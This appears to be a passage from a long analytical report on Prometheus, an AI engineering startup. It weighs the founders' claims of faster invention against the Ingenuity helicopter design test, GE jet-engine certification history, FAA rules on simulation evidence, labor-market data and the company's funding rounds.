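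Choosing the layout is much weaker evidence. Ingenuity is famous, and NASA has published its dimensions, photographs of it and many technical papers. A model trained on this material could suggest two stacked rotors without calculating anything. A random choice among the three layouts would also be right a third of the time. The engineer who wrote the prompt knew NASA's answer and may have unintentionally hinted at it. Someone who spent years on Ingenuity would also probably see a similar design as a good one.

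A sensible human engineer would also study Ingenuity before designing another Mars helicopter, so copying isn't wrong in itself. But a tool for inventing things also has to work when there is no earlier design to copy.

An easy first check would be to give the same prompt to an ordinary LLM. If its design also had stacked rotors, the layout would be no evidence that Prometheus's physics models contributed anything.

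Testers could separate reasoning from recall by changing the conditions until the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the prompt described a planet like Mars but with air 50 percent denser. At the same blade speed and angle, the helicopter would need a third less blade area. A system that calculates would make the blades smaller, while one repeating what it had read would give dimensions close to Ingenuity's. Starostina and colleagues' test with shuffled strain values worked similarly.

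The same approach works for the layout. Ingenuity traveled to Mars folded under a rover, which favors stacked rotors because they sweep the same circle. With a wide, flat storage space and a heavier load, several rotors side by side might be better. NASA engineers have already drawn up a six-rotor concept for a larger Mars helicopter, so a tester would need a combination of gravity, air, load and storage space with no published design. The tester should try dozens of combinations, since one correct answer could again be luck.

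Even a perfect score would cover only the early part of the job. Space Daily describes Ingenuity's rotors as one part of a complete system that also had to survive long enough to make its 72 flights. A helicopter on Mars has to keep its battery warm through the night, and it has to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. 宇航猿 does not mention a heater, a flight controller or a prototype in the Prometheus design. The design is best understood as a concept study. Choosing a layout is usually quick, so the tools would save little time unless they carried the design much further.

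### Two projects at Blue Origin

Blue Origin has also privately tested the tools on two projects, according to 宇航猿, which doesn't name the projects or give any results. Bezos told Sorkin in May that the tools would help companies like Blue Origin "immensely", GeekWire reported. The trials are a step beyond that prediction, though their start date is unknown and they could already have been under way when he made it.

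Blue Origin is a good place for a trial. Its engineers have real requirements and deadlines, and can put a new part on a test stand next to the one it would replace. They also have records of how long earlier parts took to design, which would provide the baseline missing from the 12-hour claim.

Bezos owns Blue Origin and is co-chief executive of Prometheus, so he has little reason to publicize a disappointing result. Blue Origin's engineers may also find it awkward to report that tools from their owner's other company did not help them. A repeat purchase by an outside customer would be better evidence that the tools are useful.

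Blue Origin could still provide useful evidence by publishing the history of a single valve, including the specification, the hours people worked, the rejected designs and the test stand results. A valve would be a better example than an analog chip because a workshop can make a prototype without waiting for a chip factory. If Blue Origin then flew the valve on New Glenn, its large rocket, the flight would be much stronger evidence than a private trial, since a failure could destroy the rocket.

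## Whether a ten-year project could take one year

Bezos and Bajaj have made one claim about speed that outsiders can check against public records. Bezos told Axios that asking a manufacturer for "the exact same engine but with 10% more thrust" could mean a ten-year program because jet engines are so complex. In the CNBC interview, Faber asked whether Prometheus could cut ten years to as little as one. Bajaj said "Absolutely," and Bezos said yes. Bajaj then imagined new generations of engines arriving in months instead of a decade.

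The founders estimate that increasing an existing engine's thrust by 10% and creating the next generation of engine would each take ten years, though the first should be much easier. Engine makers and regulators publish enough dates to check both estimates.

### Ten percent more thrust

GE Aviation, now GE Aerospace, once did almost exactly what Bezos describes. Its first GE90, an engine for the Boeing 777, received approval in February 1995 at 84,700 pounds of thrust, according to GE Aviation's *GE9X continues march toward certification* (2018). A later version, the GE90-90B, produces 94,000 pounds at takeoff, 11 percent more. GE applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration for approval of that version in August 1994 and received it 23 months later, according to dates in the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *TADS No. 611*, a data sheet on the GE90 family.

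GE needed few changes to get there. It improved the path of the gas through the turbines and changed the rating plug, a part that sets how much thrust the engine's computer will allow. These changes were enough because GE had designed the GE90 so that its thrust could later be raised to about 125,000 pounds.

Larger increases in thrust were harder. The GE90-115B has 19 percent more thrust than the GE90-94B and took 37 months from application to certificate. GE had to change the fan, both compressors and the high-pressure turbine, and raise the limit on exhaust temperature by 60°C. The core can also spin 3.4 percent faster. Centrifugal load rises with the square of speed, so the load on the same blade would be about 7 percent higher. The engine is also 11 percent heavier.

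The application dates leave out earlier work. GE, for example, was testing the GE90-94B in 1995 but did not apply for its certificate until 1999. Even so, GE raised the thrust of the GE90 family by 36 percent in about eight and a half years. Taking ten years to gain 10 percent therefore looks like an unusually bad case, perhaps that of an engine already at the limit of its materials.

### A new engine

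Ten years is realistic for a new generation of jet engine. Wings' *GE9X engine achieves FAA certification* reports that GE began designing and testing the GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X, in 2013. Some component tests started even earlier, since GE says they lasted about a decade.

| | GE90 | GE9X |
|---|---|---|
| First complete engine runs | March 1993 | March 2016 |
| First flight on a test aircraft | December 1993 | March 2018 |
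| FAA certification | February 1995 | September 2020 |
| Time from first run to certification | 23 months | 54 months |
| Airline service | November 1995 | planned for 2027 |

By July 2018 GE had finished a third of the GE9X's 25 major test campaigns and expected certification the next year. Then it found that the compressor's stators, the fixed blades between the spinning ones, were not durable enough. Aviation Week's *GE9X Engine For Boeing 777X Earns FAA Certification* reports that this delayed the certification tests for several months in 2019 while GE redesigned the parts.

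The GE9X took more than twice as long as the GE90 to get from first run to certificate, despite 23 more years of progress in computer simulation. The stators explain only part of the difference, because GE's original target already allowed about three years. The GE9X was also harder to develop, since it compresses air to 60 times its original pressure and uses more ceramic composite parts than any earlier GE engine. Engineers seem to have used better tools to attempt more rather than to finish sooner. Prometheus's customers might do the same, which would reduce fuel consumption but would not give them an engine in a year.

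### Amdahl's law

The time people spend preparing and checking a 12-hour design limits how much time the tools save, and the same limit applies to a whole engine program. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the general rule in 1967. If $p$ is the share of the time that can be accelerated, and that share becomes $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose the tools can speed up design and simulation, which take four years, or 40 percent, of a ten-year program. If that work goes 10 times faster, the program takes 6.4 years, and if it goes 100 times faster, the program still takes just over six. Even if Prometheus could design a whole engine in 12 hours, the other six years would remain. For the program to take one year, the tools would have to make about 91 percent of it 100 times faster.

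The 40 percent is only an illustration, because neither GE nor Prometheus has published a real share. The GE9X dates allow a rough estimate. When the first complete engine ran, 33 to 41 percent of the time to certification had passed, depending on the month in 2013 when GE started. If GE had done all the work before that run 100 times faster, it would still have needed about four and a half years after it. The estimate is rough because GE was testing physical components before the run and redesigning parts after it.

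### Where the test years go

The engines spend little of that time running. The GE9X test engines ran for just under 5,000 hours for certification, according to GE Aviation's *GE9X engine achieves FAA certification* (2020). GE counted nine test engines, while FlightGlobal counted eight. Divided among eight engines, the total is about 625 hours each, or 26 days of continuous running. The first engine ran for 168 hours, or one week, but GE did not start the second until 14 months after the first one's debut.

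An engine could also, in principle, complete the endurance test in weeks, although software can't shorten the required running time. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for the GE9X required at least 18.75 hours at takeoff thrust and 45 hours at the highest thrust the engine can sustain continuously, mostly with the gas at its temperature limit. GE also had to run 300 cycles between idle and high power, and start the engine 100 times, 25 of them after a shutdown of at least two hours.

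The rest of the time goes into building the engines, fitting sensors, taking the engines apart after each test and deciding what to change. Some tests also wreck the hardware. Separate FAA *Special Conditions* (2017) on the fan blades required GE to let one break off in a running engine and show that the engine could contain it. For the GE90-115B, the FAA required a test with large flocking birds, which engineers fire into the engine at high speed. Icing tests need cold air, which GE gets in winter at its test site in Winnipeg.

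A manufacturer with enough money could build more engines and run more tests at once, so a much shorter test campaign may be physically possible. But GE's 2018 schedule, set before the trouble with the stators, still allowed 20 to 31 months from the start of the certification program to the certificate. To deliver an engine in a year, a company would have to test it about twice as fast as GE planned and spend almost no time designing or building it.

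Building the engine could easily take most of the year. Bajaj told CNBC that manufacturing a jet engine involves "many hundreds of thousands of processes", and GE shares the work on the GE9X with companies including Safran, IHI and MTU Aero Engines. An engineer can change the shape of a turbine blade on a screen in a minute, but the foundry then has to make new molds and trial castings. If the first complete set of parts took nine months to arrive, engineers would have three months left for all the testing. Prometheus's tools might help by proposing shapes that are easier to cast, but they can't shorten the wait before a supplier starts on an order.

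Certification also covers production. The FAA required GE to identify the manufacturing constraints that would keep the blades' attachments consistent from one engine to the next, so passing a test with one carefully made prototype was not enough.

### Faults that take years to find

The GE9X still has not entered airline service, partly because of delays to the aircraft, and GE has kept finding problems. In February 2026 it disclosed a possible durability problem with a seal connecting the front and rear sections of the engine. Further tests showed that the seal would not last as long as GE had expected. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, a Reuters report from September, says that GE has redesigned the seal and that the new part needs its own FAA approval.

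GE's finance chief said he was confident that the seal would not delay the aircraft's entry into service. But Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays because the engines had not yet been approved, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, an article on the German news site airliners.de. In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also said that the aircraft's certification was heading for another delay.

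A faster program does not make slow wear appear sooner. If airlines had received the GE9X soon after it was certified in 2020, the old seal might have worn out on their aircraft instead of in GE's tests.

Other faults appear after years of flying. The FAA has proposed a safety order for several Pratt & Whitney engines used on older 777s after its engineers analyzed a single compressor problem in a different engine and concluded that the older engines might also be at risk. Simulation can help with such an analysis, but only after someone notices a fault that had not been simulated because nobody had thought of it.

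### Fewer prototypes

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the job stays as it is. The founders have a good answer to this, because they hope to need fewer prototypes, which would shorten the slow part too.

Suppose a ten-year program consists of four years of design and four 18-month rounds of building and testing. Making the design work 100 times faster would shorten the program to about six years. If the predictions are also accurate enough for the first prototype to pass, three of the four rounds disappear and the program takes about 18 months and two weeks, which is much closer to what the founders promise. More than half of the time saved comes from the accurate predictions, because they remove those three rounds.

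During the GE9X's development, a simulation that predicted the weakness of the stators would have saved GE several months and a redesign. A good prediction about the seal would have saved it another redesign.

But both faults were durability problems, which are among the hardest to predict. GE's engineers missed them despite having conventional simulations and years of component tests. Whether a part wears out early can depend on vibration, small differences between parts and thousands of hours of heating and cooling. Learned simulators are also weakest on unfamiliar shapes, and a new generation of engine is likely to contain many of them.

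Even in the favorable example, the project takes a year and a half, because one round of building and testing takes more than a year. Reducing ten years to five seems achievable if the tools work, and three years might be possible with fewer prototypes. Developing a new airliner engine in one year would require manufacturers, suppliers and regulators to change their work as much as Prometheus hopes to change engineering.

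The founders' claim is more plausible for engines that never carry airline passengers. A rocket engine, for instance, does not need the airworthiness certificate a jet engine needs, because the FAA licenses launches instead. Blue Origin could therefore try a new design much sooner than GE could, though a failure would still be expensive.

### What regulators accept from a simulation

Regulators allow manufacturers to replace some tests with calculations, and a few requirements can't be met any other way. The FAA's conditions for the GE9X fan blades limit the chance of a dangerous failure in a blade's attachment to less than one in a billion per flight hour. The GE90 fleet had logged just over 80 million flight hours by 2018, after more than 22 years in service. Nobody can run a test engine for a billion hours, so GE had to calculate the probability. The FAA accepted "test or analysis" for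 lightning strikes, but it required a physical test to show that the engine could contain a broken blade.

The FAA has no list of approved simulation programs. Pellettiere and Moorcroft, two FAA specialists in crash safety, explained in *M&S Issues in the FAA* (2023) that the agency "approves the data, not the analytical technique". This partly helps Prometheus, because the FAA would not reject a result merely because it came from a neural network. However, a manufacturer would have to show that the model was accurate for the part and conditions in question. Evidence that it was accurate for a valve would count for little on a turbine blade, so it would be harder to get a "general" engineer certified than to sell it.

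Pellettiere and Moorcroft, who were giving their own views, had seen simulations of aircraft seats go badly wrong. In one project, a company predicted that a seat would stay attached to the floor in a crash, but it broke loose in the physical test. The company's simulation had divided the floor fitting into pieces too large to show the failure. The company argued that its process had worked because the test caught the mistake, but the FAA replied that it had failed, since the company was asking for permission to skip that test in future.

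In another project, three groups ran conventional simulations of the same seat, following the same company manual. One predicted a result 15 percent over the legal limit, while the others predicted 15 and 40 percent under it. A jet engine is much more complicated than a seat, and a learned model adds uncertainty about what was in its training data.

A manufacturer can build trust in a simulation by submitting its prediction before running the test. The FAA has taken part in several such projects. They would suit Prometheus well, but they save no time at first, because the manufacturer still has to do all the usual tests, plus extra paperwork.

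European regulators are moving in the same direction. In *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed guidance on using simulation as evidence for the structures of large aircraft. The guidance did not cover the internal parts of engines. Manufacturers of composite airframes still rely heavily on physical testing, which causes some of the cost and delay in developing aircraft, according to the conference abstract *Reliability of Composite Analysis*.

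US certification rules may become lighter. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules for airliners and their propulsion systems, partly so that it would need to write fewer special conditions for individual designs. The GE9X needed a special endurance test because the standard one did not suit the engine's cooling system, and the FAA issued that test almost 22 months after GE had applied for a certificate. Inventive designs are more likely to need such exceptions, so reducing the need for them could matter a lot to a company that wants to speed up invention. But the main changes listed in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* concern cabin interiors, propeller controls and thrust reversers, and none of them would remove an endurance run or a bird test.

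Newer kinds of aircraft may be an easier place to start. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FAA has become more willing to consider different ways of showing that a design is safe, and has agreed to share those methods with four other regulators that are certifying air taxis and similar aircraft. In 2025 SAE International published *ARP7094*, a recommended practice for using simulation to certify these aircraft, but it doesn't cover structural design.

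The FAA has no specific rule on designs made with AI, according to the consultancy JDA Solutions in *BWB and AI*. The consultancy expects the FAA to treat AI output like any other design data, which must meet existing safety requirements, and not as a substitute for an engineer's judgment. If so, Prometheus would not need permission to design an engine, but its customer would still need the same evidence that the engine meets those requirements.

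### Bridges, drugs and knives

This is close to how Bezos thinks governments should regulate AI more broadly. When Faber asked about calls for more government involvement, Bezos pointed to a bridge outside the window and said he was glad that engineering standards made it unlikely to fall down. He also praised the safety rules for aircraft and drugs, and said he saw no reason similar rules would not eventually apply to tools built with AI. But he wanted governments to "regulate the application level", and said they should not accidentally outlaw the knife just because someone might misuse it.

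This approach works well for jet engines because the FAA can reject an unsafe engine whether a person or a computer designed it. The approach also means that some of the time Bezos's tools cannot save is due to the rules he praises.

The argument for also regulating the underlying models is that application regulators never see some of the dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a November essay that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. He wants federal rules for every company developing the most advanced AI, but his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to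 Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Neither Amodei nor Bezos is a neutral judge, because both run companies that such rules could help or hurt.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on laws written for other industries. They compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Their objection weakens the comparison with bridges. Bridge standards work because engineers have long experience of how bridges fail and a local authority inspects each bridge, while a general AI model has thousands of uses, many of which no agency inspects.

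Prometheus's goal complicates the knife comparison. A tool that could design any physical product could also help someone design a weapon, and that person would not seek approval from a regulator such as the FAA. Even with honest customers, if a model underestimated how quickly a certain alloy cracks, the same mistake might end up in an engine, a medical implant and a chemical plant, and three regulators would each see one unexplained failure. A rule could require the model's developer to report the error to all its customers as soon as one of them found it.

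## What faster engineering would do to engineers' jobs

Bezos told Hoffman that if a product that takes 100 engineers ten years could take ten engineers one year, "you're just going to get way more things built." That change would cut the work from 1,000 engineer-years to 10. An industry that starts one such project every year would then need 10 engineers instead of 1,000. To keep all 1,000 employed, it would have to start 100 projects a year.

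Bezos gave a smaller number to *The Wall Street Journal*. He said that "even though you're shrinking the number of people needed by 10x", AI would create "more than 10x" as many opportunities, according to The Independent's *Jeff Bezos rejects fear that AI will take humans’ jobs* (2026). Ten times as many projects would be enough to employ the same number of engineers if each project took as long as it does now. But in the example he gave Hoffman, each team also finishes ten times sooner. Ten times as many teams would then each start projects ten times as often, which would require 100 times as many projects.

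Few projects are likely to shrink that much, since building and testing take so long, and a smaller saving in labor takes fewer extra projects to offset. NASA's computer-designed antennas took about 40 percent less labor than a conventional one, so building two-thirds more of them would have kept the same people busy. The founders' promise about jobs therefore becomes harder to keep as their tools improve.

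### When cheaper design creates enough work

According to The Deep Dive (2026), the key question is whether AI cuts the labor in each project faster than it raises the number of projects. If companies start $N$ projects a year and each takes $h$ engineer-years, they employ about $Nh$ engineers. If AI divides $h$ by $k$, employment falls unless $N$ grows by at least a factor of $k$.

How much $N$ grows depends partly on price. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose engineers' pay makes up a share $s$ of a project's cost and customers get the whole saving. If the elasticity stays constant, employment holds when

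$$\left(1-s+\frac{s}{k}\right)^{-\varepsilon}\ge k$$

If engineers' pay were the only cost of a project, a demand elasticity of 1 would be enough to preserve their jobs. But companies also pay for prototypes, test equipment and factories. If engineers account for half the cost, saving 99 percent of their time makes a project only about half as expensive, and companies would have to take on 100 times as many projects to keep the same number of engineers employed. That would require an elasticity of about 6.7, which would be extraordinarily high. If the tools only halved the engineers' work, an elasticity of 2.4 would be enough.

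The formula leaves out the value of speed. Companies would attempt some projects if they took one year but not if they took ten. Bezos told CNBC that 99.9 percent of people's ideas never leave their heads because they are too hard to carry out. If that were literally true, people could carry out a hundred times as many ideas and still act on only 10 percent of them. He surely didn't mean the figure as a measurement, and most casual ideas are not worth building.

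The growth would probably have to come from products with few buyers. Airlines won't want 100 times as many types of jet engine, because each type needs its own spare parts and trained mechanics. Valves made for one chemical plant or surgical tools made for one hospital are more likely sources of growth. Hoffman similarly argues that AI will lead to new goods as well as cheaper ones, and cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that most of AI's contribution to economic growth by 2030 will come from extra consumption. That forecast covers the whole economy and is little help in estimating how many engineers the new goods would need.

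### The predicted labor shortage

Bajaj told CNBC that invention is what really creates jobs, and that more of it would mean more jobs in both engineering and manufacturing. Bezos said the resulting productivity would let people buy more with less money. Some two-earner households would then choose to live on one income, some workers would give up overtime, and employers would run short of labor. In May he had told Sorkin that food and housing construction would get cheaper too, provided that governments did not regulate AI too early. He repeated the forecast at VivaTech in Paris, where he said that people have "endless" things they want to do (Gioino, 2026, *AI is going to create a labor shortage*).

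This argument combines several predictions, and some could come true without the others.

The prediction that companies will start more projects is the easiest to check, because Prometheus's customers could count the products they develop before and after they adopt the tools. They should count only products they build, since a company may simulate a thousand valve designs and sell only one.

More projects would mean more engineering jobs only if the condition above holds. Testing that would require evidence from a whole industry, because a company with better tools might hire engineers while its competitors lay off a larger number.

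Higher living standards would show up as higher incomes, after inflation, for ordinary households. Bezos thinks this would happen almost automatically, and told Faber that the benefits of inventions such as the plow "can't help but be shared".

The prediction that fewer people will look for work is harder to test. People who can afford to stay home and people who have given up on finding a job both leave the labor force, so researchers would have to ask them why they left. Pay is another clue, because employers who can't find workers usually have to offer more.

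History partly supports Bezos. The working week in American factories fell from about 60 hours in the 1890s to about 40 in the 1940s as the country grew richer. But between 1960 and 2000, income per person more than doubled, and the share of married women who were in the labor force rose from about 30 percent to about 60 percent. Higher pay makes a day off easier to afford, but it also increases the income a worker gives up by taking one.

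Even a real labor shortage might not help the engineers whose work the tools take over. If one earner in many households stopped working, hospitals might be badly short of nurses, but a valve designer would need years of training to become a nurse.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Bezos told Sorkin that software engineers would benefit from AI too, because their real job is to identify problems and help solve them. Software is a useful test of this kind of claim because AI tools are more advanced there than in mechanical engineering.

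The most detailed data cover many occupations, including software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks an LLM could take on. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while employment in the other three had grown by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In data from a year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

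Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had, so much of the change would not appear in layoff figures. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist with their work.

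Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The figures for software alone are older. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan that quotes the first version of the same study. But ADP Research found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. AI coding tools were still fairly weak then, so something else must explain much of that decline.

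Other researchers disagree about whether junior workers are worse off than senior ones, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI employed fewer junior workers relative to senior ones, mainly because they slowed junior hiring. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings for junior and senior workers had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in a large government survey of households.

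Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in some jobs exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason. But these data show neither mass unemployment nor the labor shortage Bezos expects. They also don't give separate figures for mechanical or aerospace engineers, whose AI tools are newer.

### Experience that nobody wrote down

The payroll study suggests which engineers might be most at risk. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the study's three authors, distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

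Bezos's remark about reading a thousand books on gymnastics implies that engineering knowledge is largely tacit. This has protected experienced engineers, such as someone who has cast metal parts for 20 years, from language models. They may lose some of that protection if Prometheus succeeds in training its models on records of such experience, including where a foundry worker puts the insulation after finding a crack.

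Senior developers now use AI to do the entry-level work that juniors used to learn from, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The paper draws on interviews with 14 software engineers, eight of them juniors about to enter the workforce. That is too few to establish how common the practice is, though it fits the decline in hiring.

The same could happen in mechanical engineering. A graduate may spend years setting up simulations and correcting drawings before she can recognize a bad valve at a glance. Companies will need people with that skill to check AI-made designs, but each has an incentive to let a competitor pay to train them.

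### What CAD did to drafters

Engineering has sped up before, on a smaller scale. Drafters once turned engineers' sketches into exact drawings by hand, and changing one dimension could mean redrawing a whole sheet. Computer-aided design (CAD) made such changes much faster, and AutoCAD brought it to personal computers in 1982.

The number of drafters in the US fell by roughly a fifth, from about 320,000 in 1980 to about 250,000 in 2008, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same period, the number of engineers rose by a third, from about 1.2 million to 1.6 million. The comparison is approximate because the bureau changed its categories between those years.

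Bezos could fairly cite engineers as evidence for his view, because the US employed more of them as design became cheaper. But total US employment grew faster, by more than 40 percent, so engineers' share of all jobs fell slightly.

CAD automated the drafter's main task but only assisted the engineer. Companies may well have ordered more drawings when each took less time, but not enough to keep every drafter employed, and engineers could do some of the drawing themselves with CAD. Prometheus's tools are supposed to do engineering, so engineers could lose jobs as drafters did.

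Drafting jobs declined slowly after AutoCAD appeared. More than a decade later, in the mid-1990s, there were still about 300,000 drafters, which gave many of them time to finish their careers or learn the software. The number fell to about 200,000 by the late 2010s, but much of that drop came with the 2008 recession and the collapse in construction, which employs many drafters. Bezos told Faber that the change from AI would come "piece by piece" and be very significant within about ten years, which would leave engineers less time to adapt than drafters had.

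### What economists doubt

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from workers, and that demand for labor recovers only if productivity rises enough or new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. They found that in the United States, automation displaced workers faster in the 30 years after 1987 than in the 40 years before, while new tasks appeared more slowly. For engineers, new tasks might include checking AI designs or developing products that used to cost too much, but there may not be enough of them to replace the work that automation removes.

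In Bezos's own example, the steam engine, wages lagged behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up later, so Bezos is right about the long run, but a worker could have spent an entire career waiting for that to happen.

Current estimates of AI job losses are small beside the whole labor market. Gioino reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 16,000 US jobs a month, which adds up to about 0.1 percent of all jobs over a year. US employers blamed AI for 21,490 of the job cuts they announced in April 2026, more than a quarter of the total, according to Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn’t Worried About AI Taking Jobs*. That count relies on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many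 people. Gioino lists Amazon among the companies that cited AI as a driver of cuts, but Bezos told Sorkin that Amazon's layoffs were "not because of AI".

HCAMag's *Bezos says get ready for talent shortages, not mass AI layoffs* contrasts Bezos's forecast with the warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei of painful disruption in office work, and concludes that they cannot both be right. In engineering, both could be right, because companies might compete for people who can judge a jet engine design while new graduates of the same universities struggle to find a first job.

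### Who buys the bulldozer

The founders reply that they are building tools for engineers. Bezos told Faber that "the engineer is the customer" and that the company wanted to make engineers' lives better in every way. He had given Sorkin the analogy of a software engineer digging out his basement with a shovel, and said the engineer should be happy if somebody hands him a bulldozer.

A man digging his own basement keeps all the time a digging machine saves him. A laborer paid by the hour may lose his job, because the builder may now need one driver instead of ten diggers. Most engineers are employees, and their employers would buy the tools. Bezos, for example, described Blue Origin to Axios as a "case study for a customer of Prometheus." An employer can use the saved time to start more projects or to pay fewer people, and making the tool pleasant to use does not determine which it will choose.

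The reply is more convincing for engineers who want to work for themselves. If ten people could develop what now takes a hundred, some of the engineers who lost their jobs could form a small startup and compete with their old employer. They would still have to pay for prototypes and tests, and for Prometheus's tools, which do not yet have a public price.

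## Funding, computing power and ties to Amazon

Prometheus has not announced any customers, so for now its investors pay for nearly everything it does. Published totals of their investment differ by billions of dollars, and reporters seem to have counted some of it twice.

### Three reports, probably two rounds

| Date of report | Amount | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $6.2 billion | not given |
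| April 2026 | $10 billion | about $38 billion |
| June 2026 | $12 billion | $41 billion |

Axios calls the $6.2 billion a Series A and names Bezos as its largest backer. He told Faber that he had also invested in the June Series B but didn't say how much. Axios also names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, the asset manager BlackRock, and the investment firms DST Global and Arch Venture Partners as investors in the June round.

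The April figures probably refer to the Series B while it was still being raised, although Sacra, their source, describes a completed round with JPMorgan and BlackRock among the participants. Subtracting the new money from each valuation gives a pre-money valuation of $28 billion in April and $29 billion in June, a small difference given that the April valuation was approximate. Investors probably agreed on a pre-money valuation of about $29 billion, and another $2 billion then came in on the same terms. This also explains the $29 billion valuation that circulated in June alongside the $41 billion one.

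The April round appears to be the same as the June one. If they had been separate, Prometheus's valuation would have fallen from $38 billion after the April round to $29 billion just before the June money arrived, and nobody reported a drop of almost a quarter in two months. An extra round between Series A and Series B would also have had no letter of its own.

The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but in November Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion, according to 宇航猿. 宇航猿 adds that the June round included some earlier funding arrangements, which it doesn't describe. That would explain the difference of about $3.7 billion.

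The offer letter that Bajaj discussed with Anandkumar and Jenik suggests how the overlap could have arisen. It mentioned "committed rounds" of financing through Series B. A commitment is a promise to pay later, often once a company has reached some goal. If $3.7 billion of the original $6.2 billion was a promise that investors kept by paying into the Series B, reporters would have counted that money in November 2025 and again in June.

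Alternatively, $14.5 billion may be the cash received so far, with investors still owing the rest, or Bezos may have been speaking imprecisely. His figure is still a better guide to what Prometheus has raised than the sum of the amounts reported in headlines, but it comes from a single Chinese account of what he said on stage.

### What $12 billion bought

The Series B investors got $12/41$ of the company, or about 29 percent. Someone who owned 10 percent before the round and bought nothing more would own about 7.1 percent afterwards. These figures hold even if some of the $12 billion had been promised earlier, as long as the investors who promised it received their shares at the June price.

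Bezos's stake in Prometheus depends on the price of the Series A and on how he and Bajaj divided the founders' shares, neither of which is public.

Investors valued the company at $29 billion excluding the new money, or about $193 million for each of its 150 employees at the time. Some of the $29 billion was probably cash left over from the Series A.

Startup investors also usually receive preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold at a low price. A valuation counts every share as worth as much as the newest one, so it tends to overstate the company's value. The terms of Prometheus's shares are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of any overstatement.

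Sacra reports that the round had no lead investor. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, studies the company closely and often takes a board seat, and smaller investors rely on that work. JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs can study a company themselves, but with no lead investor and a co-chief executive among the buyers, it is harder to tell who negotiated the price with Prometheus.

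According to Sacra, DST Global and Arch are the only Silicon Valley-style investors among the shareholders. Prometheus instead sought private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds with large holdings in physical industries. These investors could introduce it to manufacturers, which would help because the company needs both customers and data, but they may have less experience evaluating AI laboratories.

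### Computers and simulations

Salaries can account for only a small part of the spending. Even if each of 250 employees cost $1 million a year, $14.5 billion would pay them for 58 years.

Bezos told Faber that compute was "a big chunk of the funding we've raised" and that creating data was also very expensive. He said Prometheus had enough compute in June but would need more. 宇航猿 reports that the company has already committed much of its funding to buying computing power under Kyle Kosic, who joined in early 2026.

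At the assumed price of $3 an hour for a graphics chip, half of the Series B, or $6 billion, would pay for about 76,000 chips running continuously for three years. Colossus, the supercomputer Kosic helped to build at xAI, started with about 100,000 in 2024. By the standards of that year, Prometheus would have enough chips for a large AI laboratory.

The cost of the data depends mostly on what Prometheus simulates. Huang and Stuart's detailed car simulation used 256 processor cores for 107 minutes, or about 457 core-hours. If a core costs 4 cents an hour, that is roughly $18, and a million such simulations would cost $18 million, a small sum for this company. But a simulation that takes 61,000 core-hours, like the example in the lecture slides on neural simulators, would cost $2,440, and a million of those would cost $2.4 billion. Multiphysics simulations of whole engines would probably cost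 closer to the higher figure, and physical experiments would cost extra.

Long contracts for compute are also risky. They protect Prometheus from shortages, but it would have to keep paying if prices fell or if its researchers found a method that needed a different kind of chip. Conventional simulations often need more precise arithmetic than AI training does, so the best machines for generating simulation data may differ from the best ones for training models on it.

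Bezos said he was not thinking about a Series C "quite yet". With more than $8 billion of apparently new money since 2025, he could afford to wait, unless the company itself carries out the plan to buy manufacturers.

### A price without a product

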